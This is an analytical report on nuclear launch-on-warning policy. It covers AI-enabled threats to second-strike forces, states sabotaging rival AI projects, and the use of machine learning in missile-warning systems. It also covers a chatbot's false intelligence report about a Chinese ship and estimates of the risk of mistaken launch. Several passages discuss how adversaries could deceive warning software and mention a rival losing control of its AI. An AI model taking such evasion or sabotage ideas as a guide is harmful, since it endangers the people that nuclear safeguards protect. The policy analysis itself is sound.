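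The best argument for launching on warning as a hedge is probably that it can help even if a state misses a rival's breakthrough. The state cannot build submarines in response to a breakthrough it has not noticed, but if it can already launch promptly, its silo missiles have some protection even when it has misjudged how well its other missiles are hidden. But the states best able to launch promptly are the large powers, which are also the hardest to disarm. Smaller nuclear powers generally lack a full warning network of their own, and several are close to their main rival.

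### Attacking the rival's AI instead

Governments may change their plans long before anyone settles whether an AI-enabled disarming strike would work. Su and colleagues warn that fear for its second-strike forces could push a state to adopt launch on warning or launch under attack, which they call destabilising. They add that AI has not yet been directly linked to states' efforts to build such postures. Some analysts think India is developing the capability. It now stores some missiles in sealed canisters, and crews can fit their warheads in advance. It has also reportedly discussed buying long-range warning radars from Russia.

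States have alternatives to launching on warning. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from the Livermore weapons laboratory, which argues that the United States should build road-mobile missiles in case AI and better sensors expose its submarines. But a government that already feels exposed may not be willing to wait for new missiles. Horowitz (2026) argues that predictions of instability tend to rest on strong negative assumptions about how governments will handle uncertainty, and that the risks of AI might make leaders more cautious.

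A state might also try to stop a rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to do this if a project threatens to give one country lasting dominance, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would begin with espionage and covert tampering with training runs, and could move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and eventually missile strikes. The AI-enabled weapons the paper warns of include sensors that make the ocean transparent, systems that locate mobile launchers, machines that generate elaborate deceptions, and a missile defence that stops retaliation.

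If launching on warning protected a state from disarmament, that state should have less reason to sabotage its rival's AI, but the effect is probably small. Delaney estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American lead in superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that China would then act, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage or the threat of it delays AI development by at least six months. If confidence in a prompt launch reduced the first estimate to 50 per cent, the result would still be 18 per cent.

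Hendrycks and colleagues describe several dangers unrelated to disarmament. A rival might lose control of its AI, or use it to destroy power grids and other infrastructure while leaving nuclear weapons alone. It might also become so rich that its competitors no longer mattered much, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers a serious risk for Russia. A country cannot prevent any of this by launching on warning. And if it believes that AI will eventually let a rival disable its warning system, it has good reason to attack the AI project while it can still launch its missiles in time.

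Prompt launch might even make sabotage more tempting, because a state that can launch its missiles in time has less fear that its victim will respond by disarming it. Sabotage probably wouldn't remove the need for prompt launch. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that attacks on AI projects would probably only delay them, since developers can restore earlier versions of a model and spread their computers over many sites. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going. A state that expects only a delay will want protection for when the delay ends. Pimpale therefore expects frightened governments both to rely more on launching on warning and to target their rivals' AI industries.

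Doing both would be dangerous. Winter-Levy warns that anything resembling a cyberattack on nuclear command could start an escalating crisis, and the victim of an attack on military computers might not know at first what the intruder was after. Missile attacks would be worse. Delaney's list of possible attacks on American AI includes conventional strikes on data centres and nuclear explosions high above the country to burn out electronics. In both cases, American sensors would detect approaching ballistic missiles but could not identify their payloads, and a disarming strike might also begin with a high-altitude explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres in remote areas so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. That is sensible, but some of the remotest parts of the United States contain its missile silos, and warning officers might be unable to tell whether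 a missile was heading for a data centre or nearby silos.

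## AI in the warning system and its false alarms

AI would probably reduce false alarms in a missile-warning system, but that would not necessarily make launching on warning safer. Officers dismissed all the known false alarms before anyone fired. The danger is a false alarm that officers believe, and software that removes weak alarms could also make a false attack look better supported by the evidence. Nobody can measure how often that would happen, because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack.

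Computers have done part of this work for decades. According to Hays, early American warning radars used automatic signal processing to pick out possible missiles from clutter, and infrared satellites were recognising rocket plumes automatically by the 1970s. Engineers wrote the rules for those systems, whereas a machine-learning model derives its rules from examples. It can use patterns that no engineer thought of, but its developers may be unable to explain why it classified a particular signal as a missile.

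### What machine learning could do at each stage

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several possible uses for AI in warning systems. The table lists them beside past false alarms they might have helped resolve.

| Task | What the software would do | Past alarm it might have helped with | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove false tracks | Use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile | The falling rocket body that a radar in Oregon mistook for a missile in October 1979 | It might remove a real missile on an unusual path |
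| Match infrared signatures | Compare a heat signal with those of known launches | The sunlight that a Soviet satellite reported as missiles in 1983 | A new missile may match nothing on file |
| Spot faulty equipment | Look for readings that do not fit the normal pattern | The random twos on American screens in June 1980 | An attack on the sensors would also produce strange readings |
| Combine sources | Give a commander one picture drawn from satellites, radars and intelligence | The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 | An error in one source could spread to the whole picture |

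Some of these alarms had simpler remedies. NORAD, for example, dealt with the random twos through ordinary programming. None of the four uses would obviously have caught the November 1979 alarm, because the data came from a simulation meant to resemble a Soviet attack. A model trained on similar simulations might have rated the alarm highly credible.

The Norwegian rocket shows how much a model's accuracy depends on the data it receives. A program that only compared radar tracks might have reported a close match with a Trident missile and made the alarm worse. It would have had a good chance of identifying the rocket correctly if it had also received Norway's launch notice and the satellite data showing no launches from American silos.

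Faster software could also give leaders more time to decide. On Blair's schedule for the United States, satellites detect a launch by minute 1 and warning teams report their confidence by minute 4, so software could save about three minutes at most. If it saved two and the president got both, the president would have nine minutes to deliberate rather than seven. The gain would matter more in China, whose leaders might have only about a minute.

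AI cannot make radars detect a missile sooner, because the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon. If a model assigned high confidence to an attack at minute 2, leaders would still have to wait until minutes 10 to 15 for radar confirmation, and they might be more tempted to act without it. Hays warns that automation could lead a government to bypass the sensors it needs to corroborate the first report.

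### What is in service and what the Pentagon has asked for

*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported on 11 September that the Pentagon was looking for software to combine satellite images, radar, video and classified intelligence into one constantly updated picture. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, issued the request and gave companies until 24 September to respond.

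DIU's call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, specifies that new data should reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. The software must give its alerts confidence scores and show its data sources and reasoning. Alerts could go to an analyst who checks them, to a person who only supervises, or straight into an automated process. The software would also send information directly to other machines that support command and control.

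So far this is a request for prototypes. DIU does not mention nuclear launch decisions, and Peck describes the software mainly as help for missile-defence crews, who must decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors. Still, the United States uses many of the same satellites and radars for missile defence and for nuclear warning. A successful prototype could also lead to a production contract without another competition.

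According to Agahi, the systems now in service use semi-automated tools to detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, Hays reports, and the military is exploring AI that could recognise space debris and solar reflections. There is no public evidence that a machine-learning model now helps to decide whether the United States is under nuclear attack, although the government might not announce it if one did.

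Official and expert statements about AI in nuclear command do not quite agree. In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired American general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Six months earlier General Anthony Cotton, who headed Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and mentioned opportunities to bring it into the nuclear systems architecture. Hays probably describes the position best in saying that Strategic Command is exploring AI, but that the United States has made no explicit decision to use it at the critical points.

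Outsiders know less about the other nuclear powers. They do not know, for example, whether China's warning centres use the sensor-merging methods that Chinese engineers have studied.

### How the software could fail

A machine-learning model needs examples to learn from, and there are none of a real nuclear missile attack. Warning centres can supply thousands of harmless detections a year, along with data from missile tests and space launches. Developers can add simulated attacks, and DIU counts the ability to use synthetic data in a proposal's favour, but a simulation includes only what its designers expected.

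The same shortage makes testing difficult. If a model identified 300 test launches without missing one, its developers could be 95 per cent confident only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100 launches like those in the test. Countries usually test missiles one or a few at a time, often from known sites and after a public notice. A disarming strike might involve hundreds of missiles on unusually low paths, after cyberattacks had damaged the sensors. Developers can therefore measure how many false alarms a filter removes but not how likely it is to remove a real attack.

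A model can also give a wrong answer a high confidence score. The score usually reflects how well a signal fits the categories the model learned in training, and a new kind of signal may fit "missile" better than any other category. The Soviet satellite software had the same fault in 1983, but Petrov had worked on it and knew its weaknesses. Officers would find it harder to learn the weaknesses of a large machine-learning model, so Hays wants designers to use steps that people can follow.

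Adversaries could exploit these weaknesses. A rival planning a disarming strike would have little reason to fake an attack on a country that launches on warning, because that country might respond with a real one. The rival would gain more by making its missiles resemble the harmless objects that the filter removes, or by causing so many false alarms that officers stopped trusting the system. A third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight would have more reason to fake an attack.

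Adversaries could also distort strategic warning. Shanahan expects them to use fabricated recordings of leaders and disinformation written by language models. In August 2026 Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that such tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He complained that his own staff had played tricks on him with AI fakes that an outsider probably could not have detected (Defense One, 2026). Leaders who have learned to distrust what they see may hesitate over a true warning, which is tolerable if their weapons can survive the delay.

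### Operators who defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much, and Shanahan thinks it is worst when people are short of time, under stress and looking at ambiguous evidence. Software that is good at filtering out false alarms could strengthen this bias by leaving officers with less practice. In 1979 American officers considered 78 possible threats. If software had dismissed 95 per cent of them, about four would have been left. An officer who worked one shift in five would have faced a possible threat about once every 15 months, instead of about 16 times a year. The officer would also have had some reason to believe each remaining alarm, because the software had been unable to dismiss it.

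People make serious mistakes without AI too. Hays compares the effects of automated haste with the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The comparison is imperfect, because the ship's computers correctly recorded the airliner as climbing while some of the crew reported that it was descending. The crew might have done better to trust their computers more. In December 2024 another cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter jet after misidentifying it as an anti-ship missile. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Houthi forces had fired dozens of missiles at the Navy in the preceding months, so the crew had good reason to expect another. Officers who look for what they expect can misread correct data, and software that made them stop and check would be useful.

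Officers need something to check the software against. Dual phenomenology depends on satellites and radars failing for different reasons. If one model interpreted the data from both, or if two models were trained on the same simulations, a single mistake could affect both reports, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than officers assumed.

Combining all the data into one picture could also deprive officers of the direct sensor data that showed the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false. DIU's requirement that the software show where its data came from would help, but only if officers also kept separate access to the sensors and had time to check them.

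### The Chinese ship

The clearest recent case of forces preparing to act on an AI error comes from ordinary intelligence work. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that a false report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

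Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) gives CNN's account of how this happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and gave a wrong answer about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command.

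Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board it, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report. According to the extract from CNN in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), they found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They then called off the operation. (The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with finding the mistake, but this seems to be a misreading, since it was the analyst who wrote the report.)

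One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN based the story on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying.

A late check on the source of the information stopped the operation. It is not clear that any rule required the check. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. According to The Jerusalem Post, officials also told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been encouraging wider use of AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy meant to give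 three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models.

Missile warning should be safer than this case in two ways. The analyst used a general-purpose chatbot, which can produce a plausible statement about almost anything, whereas a warning system would more likely use narrow software that classifies sensor data and that engineers can test against past launches. The false report also seems to have depended on one analyst, while several command posts assess a missile warning and can compare their sensors. But the officials dealing with the ship had time to investigate and could still recall the aircraft and boarding teams, whereas a president considering a launch would not have time to investigate and could not recall the missiles once they were launched.

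The cases are more alike in what the commanders could see. Once AI had formatted the finding as a standard report, they could not tell from its appearance that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. Shanahan had warned a year before CNN's story that leaders might not know AI was shaping their view of events. He wanted them to require disclosure whenever anyone used generative AI in an assessment that supported nuclear options.

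A false report of this kind could also affect missile warning. If a chatbot had misread intelligence about a rival's missile units rather than a ship's cargo, it would have produced a false strategic warning. Officers who read it would have been more inclined to believe a false alarm from a satellite that night, even if no AI had processed the satellite's data. A government that keeps AI out of its warning centres can therefore still receive AI errors through intelligence reports.

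Agahi cites a deadlier case from the same war to show the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. A strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. This example is less clear than that of the ship, because poor target information can cause the same disaster without AI.

### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

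A government might also automate the launch itself to convince an opponent that it would carry out a threat. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether this would work in survey experiments on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a randomly assigned Russian threat against NATO countries that helped Estonia. This was either an ambiguous warning, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out.

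Explicit threats were more credible than ambiguous ones, and participants were more willing to give in to them. All three samples also provided some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective than threats that people would carry out, though Schwartz and Horowitz call it somewhat inconsistent. The threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with an ambiguous warning, an automated threat made members of the public see Russia as more dangerous and made them more willing to support military spending.

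Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but members of Parliament did not see a significant difference. That is a little worrying, since politicians are closer to the real decisions. However, samples of politicians are usually small and can miss a modest effect.

These experiments measured reactions to a threat in an imaginary crisis, so they are weak evidence of how officers would treat an AI-generated warning. They are relevant to launching on warning because, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, both policies can deter by limiting a leader's freedom to back down. A government that wanted others to believe its promise of prompt retaliation might therefore see some advantage in automating more of the process. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend this, and warn that it could raise the risk of nuclear use.

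Horowitz suggests that uncertainty about AI might make states more cautious, and this could apply to warning systems too. Leaders who do not know how well a new warning model works have a reason to wait for other evidence, and they have a reason not to provoke a rival whose automated system they do not understand. American reluctance to put AI at the critical points of nuclear command is some evidence for this. The ship is evidence against it, because commanders can only be cautious about AI if they know that someone has used it. Caution may also fade once a system has worked well for several years, which a warning system could do without facing a real attack.

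### Promises of human control

In a paper submitted to the United Nations in 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear use. Shanahan notes that the promise does not mention AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must not replace human judgment in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but their agreement is not binding. Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel joined neither statement. The United States also removed a similar promise from an early draft of its wider declaration on military AI, and the published version does not refer to nuclear weapons.

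The American defence act for fiscal 2025 includes a policy statement, which Hays quotes, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision. Cotton likewise told the Senate that a human would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing that decision.

The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning itself. The agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the decision to launch. The 2025 act names the functioning of weapons, the checking of orders and the execution of a launch, but not the sensors or the assessment of an attack. A government could comply with both the agreement and the act while letting software determine what the president sees.

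By the time a warning reached the president, software might have removed some objects as false tracks, classified the rest as missiles and combined them with intelligence reports. Officers would have turned the result into a statement of high confidence, and the head of Strategic Command would have summarised it in about a minute. A human would make the decision, as promised, but within minutes and with almost no way to check the evidence. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, makes the same point about the ship, where the chatbot was under direct human supervision. Promises of human control are still worth having because they rule out a machine launching by itself, but they do much less to prevent a person from launching in response to a machine's mistake.

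Governments can look for such errors before a crisis. In the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress required an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons and the systems that support them. Supporters call this a fail-safe review and want other nuclear states to carry out their own. For AI, Hays recommends independent audits that include attempts to deceive the software and continued testing after it enters service. Shanahan would also review conventional weapons and intelligence systems that might influence a nuclear decision, though he cautions that no simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis. Reviewers could also insert false attacks into an exercise without telling the officers, to see whether they still catch an error when the software has confirmed the attack.

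One fairly safe way to use AI would be to let it lower confidence in a warning but never raise it. Officers would still need independent reports from satellites and radars to confirm an attack. An attacker could try to exploit this by making real missiles look harmless to the software. The United States could accept that risk because its submarines could still retaliate. A country that depended on launching before impact could lose its deterrent if the software were fooled, so it would have more reason to let the software confirm attacks as well.

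## Comparing the cases: deterrent value against the risk of mistaken launch

A state gains from relying on a prompt launch only if the policy prevents more nuclear wars than it starts. Nobody can count either kind directly, because no state has attempted a nuclear disarming strike or launched missiles in response to a false alarm. Recorded false alarms, simple probability and a few published estimates narrow down the risk of a mistaken launch. One can then work out how much deterrence the policy would have to provide to outweigh that risk.

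### What the false alarms prove

| Alarm | Cause | Apparent attack | Independent check | Time to resolve | Political tension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 1978, Soviet Union | A radar unit ran its combat computer in training mode | Missiles from China, number unknown | Not known | Cancelled about 7 minutes before the expected impact | Poor relations with China, no crisis |
| 9 November 1979, United States | A simulated attack reached live displays | 1,400 missiles | Satellites and radars had detected nothing | Doubts within 1 minute, dismissal within 6–8 | Moderate |
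| 3 June 1980, United States | Probably a faulty circuit in message equipment | 2 to 2,020 missiles | Sensors had detected nothing, and command posts' displays disagreed | Doubts within 2–3 minutes, conference over after 32 | High after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Probably sunlight reflected from high clouds | 5 missiles | No launches visible in the sensor picture; radars could not have seen any yet | Minutes, exact time unknown | Very high, weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner |
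| 25 January 1995, Russia | A Norwegian research rocket | 1 missile | Satellites saw no launches from American silos | About 10 minutes | Low |

The largest false attacks were the easiest to recognize as false. In both American cases, the sensors were working and had detected nothing, so officers soon doubted reports of a thousand missiles or more. The Norwegian rocket was only a single object, but it was harder to dismiss because it was real. Having a source of information unaffected by the fault mattered more than the apparent size of the attack.

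None of the five alarms led to a launch, but five cases are too few to prove much. Even if each had carried a 45 per cent chance of starting a war, all five would have ended peacefully about one time in 20, which is the usual statistical cutoff for ruling out a hypothesis. The officers' behaviour is better evidence that the real chance was much lower.

Counting years without a mistaken launch gives a tighter limit. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) calculated that 37 years without a mistaken American or Russian launch, from 1975 to 2012, rule out an average risk above about 8 per cent a year. Extending the count to 2026 lowers the limit to about 6 per cent. A risk of 5 per cent a year, which would be appalling, is still consistent with the record. The list of alarms is also probably incomplete, since NORAD has chosen not to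 release its false-alarm figures since the mid-1980s, as Barrett and colleagues note.

A bigger gap in the record is that none of these alarms came during a crisis like that of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had their forces on high alert. Barrett and colleagues' most likely case is one such crisis in 50 years, lasting 13 to 30 days. Crises would then take up less than 0.2 per cent of the time, so five alarms occurring at random would almost certainly all fall outside them. Yet Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks the worst month of 1962 probably carried more than 10 per cent of all the risk of nuclear war over 66 years. If that is roughly right, the record leaves out the most dangerous part of the period.

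### How likely a warning is to be true

How far to believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose that on any given day a sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting an attack that is not happening, and a 99 per cent chance of reporting one that is. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that a warning is true as

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the chance of an attack that day, d is the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and f is the chance of a false alarm.

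In calm times, p might be 1 in a million. A million such days would contain one real attack and about 100 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of warnings would be true. In a crisis, p might be 1 in 1,000. A million such days would contain 1,000 attacks and about 100 false alarms. The same sensor would report 990 of the attacks, so about 91 per cent of its warnings would be true.

| Situation | Real attacks reported per million days | False alarms per million days | Chance that a warning is true |
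|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, one sensor | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| Calm, two independent sensors agree | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Calm, two sensors agree, but 1% of false alarms reach both | 0.98 | 1 | About 50% |
| Crisis, one sensor | 990 | 100 | 91% |
| Crisis, one sensor with a false alarm every year | 990 | 2,740 | 27% |

The mathematical case for dual phenomenology is that, in calm times, a second sensor raises the chance that a warning is true from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, provided that the two sensors fail independently. But if 1 in 100 false alarms reaches both sensors, the chance falls to about 50 per cent, because shared faults then cause 100 times as many double alarms as coincidence does. Shared faults are a realistic worry, since the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose in equipment that handled reports from many sensors.

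The assumed false-alarm rate, about one every 27 years, is also optimistic. In a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) counted six threat assessment conferences in six years and took this as about one false alarm a year, although at least one of the six followed a real Soviet training launch. At that rate, even in a crisis, a warning from one sensor would be false nearly three times out of four.

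The details of a warning also affect how likely it is to be true. Petrov doubted his alarm partly because he did not expect the United States to attack with only five missiles. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin that way, and false alarms often look like that, then even in a crisis the chance that the warning is true falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. This reasoning would not have helped in November 1979, because the simulated attack was a large one.

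Nobody knows p, and leaders can easily misjudge it. A leader who thinks the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in a million will be 91 per cent sure of a warning that is almost certainly false. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler quote Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD dealt with this. NORAD in effect gave strategic intelligence the same weight as satellites and as radars, and positive signs from any two of the three justified high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence could supply one of those signs, so a false alarm from a single sensor could then be enough to justify high confidence. Because NORAD worried about sabotage, it also treated an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack.

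It is reasonable to take an alarm more seriously during a crisis, because attacks are more likely then. But strategic intelligence is not always independent of the alarm. In the chain reaction that reporters asked about in June 1980, also described in an essay published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, officers would be treating the consequences of a false alarm as evidence that it was real.

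Officers may also trust a system more than it deserves. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) opposed proposals to help Russia repair its warning network, arguing that Russian officers had learned to distrust the ageing system and that a sudden upgrade could raise their confidence more than it improved the system's performance. He thought the American system was less likely to produce a serious false alarm, but that its operators were more likely to believe one. If an upgrade halved the number of false alarms but made officers three times as likely to believe each one, the risk of a mistaken launch would rise by half.

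Even a 91 per cent chance that a warning is true does not clearly justify launching. About one time in 11, the launch would start a war by mistake. In the other ten cases, deterrence would already have failed, and launching would not stop the incoming warheads. The case for relying on prompt launch must therefore rest mainly on the attacks it deters.

### How much deterrence the policy has to provide

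If a mistaken launch and a deliberate attack would do equal harm, relying on prompt launch makes a state safer only when it lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than it raises the yearly chance of a mistaken launch.

Suppose a state has one serious false alarm a decade and a 1 per cent chance of launching in response to each. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, a year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 per cent.

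Whether launch on warning is worth an added 0.1 per cent yearly risk of mistaken launch depends on how likely an attack would be without the policy. If the daily chance of attack were 1 in a million, or about 0.04 per cent a year, even perfect deterrence would not make up for the added risk. If the yearly chance were 0.2 per cent, the policy would have to halve it, and if it were 1 per cent, a reduction of a tenth would be enough.

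The United States is probably close to the first of these cases, because its submarines already give any attacker a strong reason to hold back. A state that expected to lose nearly all its weapons might reasonably think it faced the 1 per cent annual risk of attack. But that state may well have newer sensors, less warning time and less experience of false alarms. If its chance of launching on each alarm were 10 per cent, the policy would add a 1 per cent annual risk of mistaken launch, and it would have to deter every attack just to offset that risk.

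The average also obscures how much more dangerous an alarm is in a crisis. Suppose the chance of launching is 0.1 per cent for an alarm in calm times and 20 per cent for one in a crisis, and that one alarm in 20 comes in a crisis. The average is still about 1 per cent per alarm, but crisis alarms account for about 90 per cent of the risk. A state could dismiss false alarms safely for decades and learn very little about how it would handle one in a crisis.

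Assuming equal harm simplifies the comparison but could be wrong in either direction. A strike on remote silos might kill far fewer people than the full retaliation that a mistaken launch would probably bring, which counts against launch on warning. But a disarmed state might have to accept whatever terms the attacker set, which its leaders could consider almost as bad as a larger war. If the rival also adopted launch on warning and had the same rate of false alarms, the added risk of mistaken launch would double to 0.2 per cent a year.

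No nuclear power has tried to disarm another, and supporters of prompt launch can fairly cite that record in their favor too. It is as hard to interpret as the absence of mistaken launches. The threat of prompt launch may have deterred an attack, but submarines may have done so instead, or nobody may have been considering one.

### Published estimates of the risk

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, studied the chance of a severe false alarm during a superpower crisis. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayesian methods to estimate the risk of nuclear war by any route, whether a crisis, an accident or a conventional war. These two studies and those by Marsh, Hellman, and Barrett and colleagues all address different questions.

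| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh | Average wait for a false alarm that could lead to a mistaken US launch | At least 1 year with one kind of sensor; at least 19,467 years with two independent kinds |
| Wallace and colleagues | Chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis | About 50% |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yearly chance of a US or Russian launch on a false warning | Mean 2%, median 0.9%, 90% range 0.02–7% |
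| Hellman | Yearly chance that nuclear deterrence fails for any reason | About 1% |
| Lundgren | Chance of nuclear war by any route over 66 years | Over 50%, or at least about 1% a year |

Marsh used "launch on warning" for firing after one kind of sensor reports an attack and "launch under attack" for firing after two kinds agree. She assumed that false alarms arrive at random about once a year, and that two of them could cause a mistaken launch if they came within 27 minutes of each other. The chance that a second alarm follows a given one that closely is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, so the average wait for such a pair is 19,467 years. She concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident if it required both kinds of sensor to agree. But her result depends on the two kinds of sensor failing independently. If 1 in 100 of the yearly alarms affected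 both, the average wait would fall to about a century.

She also criticized a 1984 paper by Sennott and Crissey, a forerunner of the 1986 article. They had counted every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, and had assumed that a state would retaliate automatically if an alarm outlasted the time available. The number of these conferences rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, which Marsh attributed to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules for calling conferences. Her criticism is fair, and a version of it also applies to the 50 per cent figure in the later article. That figure is for an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack, but a president could still refuse to launch.

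The risk of mistaken launch depends heavily on how long officers have to resolve an alarm. Barrett and colleagues model the probability that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes as e^(−w/y), where y is the average time needed to resolve one, with a central value of 3.5 minutes. In their model, an American president who would act on one kind of sensor has about 20 minutes if the missiles seem to come from Russian territory, and about three if they seem to come from a nearby submarine. At the central value of y, about 0.3 per cent of alarms would still be unresolved after 20 minutes, and about 40 per cent after three.

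At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would bring about 21 conferences on possible threats. An alarm would outlast the time available to resolve it in about one crisis in 16 if all the conferences concerned land-based missiles, but about eight times per crisis if they all concerned submarine missiles. Barrett and colleagues therefore found that their median estimate fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year if both countries kept their missile submarines far from the other's coast and convinced each other that they were doing so. However, they warned that a country could exploit the other's trust to launch a surprise attack from close range.

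The main model uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events and conditions that would together produce a mistaken launch. It draws values for each uncertain input from a range, over 10,000 runs. The weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch once a serious false alarm reached them. For a crisis, the model treats every value between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely, which makes the average 50 per cent. For calm times, it treats the 1995 rocket as the only relevant case and uses a standard formula for events that have never happened, which gives an average of about 33 per cent.

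These averages seem much too high, at least for calm times. If leaders had only a 5 per cent chance of launching in either situation, the mean estimate of 2 per cent a year would fall to roughly 0.25 per cent. If Podvig's doubts about the 1995 alarm are justified, it should be removed from the model, but removing it would, oddly, raise the formula's assumed chance of launching in calm times to 50 per cent, because there would be one fewer example of restraint. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their American data are from 1977–83 and that they treat the Russian system as equivalent, and they advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular numbers.

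Hellman reasons from near misses. His example is Concorde, which had no fatal crashes before 2000. But its tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank, which is how the fatal accident began. Engineers could have seen the danger from how often the first steps towards a crash occurred. The method is sensible, but with nuclear near misses the likelihood of the later steps is mostly guesswork. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents, and experts disagree about how close they came to war.

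Several of the estimates are near 1 per cent a year, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Barrett and colleagues took their range for the frequency of crises from earlier work by Hellman, their conference counts from Marsh and Wallace's team, and their decision times from Wallace's team. An error in any of these sources would carry over into their result. The estimates also ought to differ, since the risk of nuclear war from all causes must be higher than the risk from false alarms alone. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), which surveys the judgements of academics and statesmen, also emphasises how uncertain the likelihood is.

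The worked example's 0.1 per cent a year is towards the low end of the range that Barrett's team found. That range is too wide to settle whether relying on prompt launch is worthwhile. A small deterrent benefit would justify the policy if the risk were 0.02 per cent a year, but no plausible benefit would if it were 7 per cent. The models are more useful for comparing remedies, because an error in the overall level of risk affects the results with and without a remedy in much the same way.

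### Keeping the option without relying on it

The United States already follows this policy. In the worked example, if the policy lowered the chance of launching on each false alarm from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the added risk would fall from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent a year. The attacker's uncertainty would preserve much of the deterrent effect. But Podvig points out that a political decision not to launch on warning leaves the technical capability in place, so leaders could reverse the decision within minutes if a warning looked serious enough.

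In *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT argue that the United States does not need even the option to launch on warning. They simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American missile silos, assuming that every Russian missile worked and that no explosion disrupted the warheads arriving after it. About 205 American missiles survived an attack with one warhead per silo, and about 102 survived an attack with all of Russia's deployed ballistic missiles.

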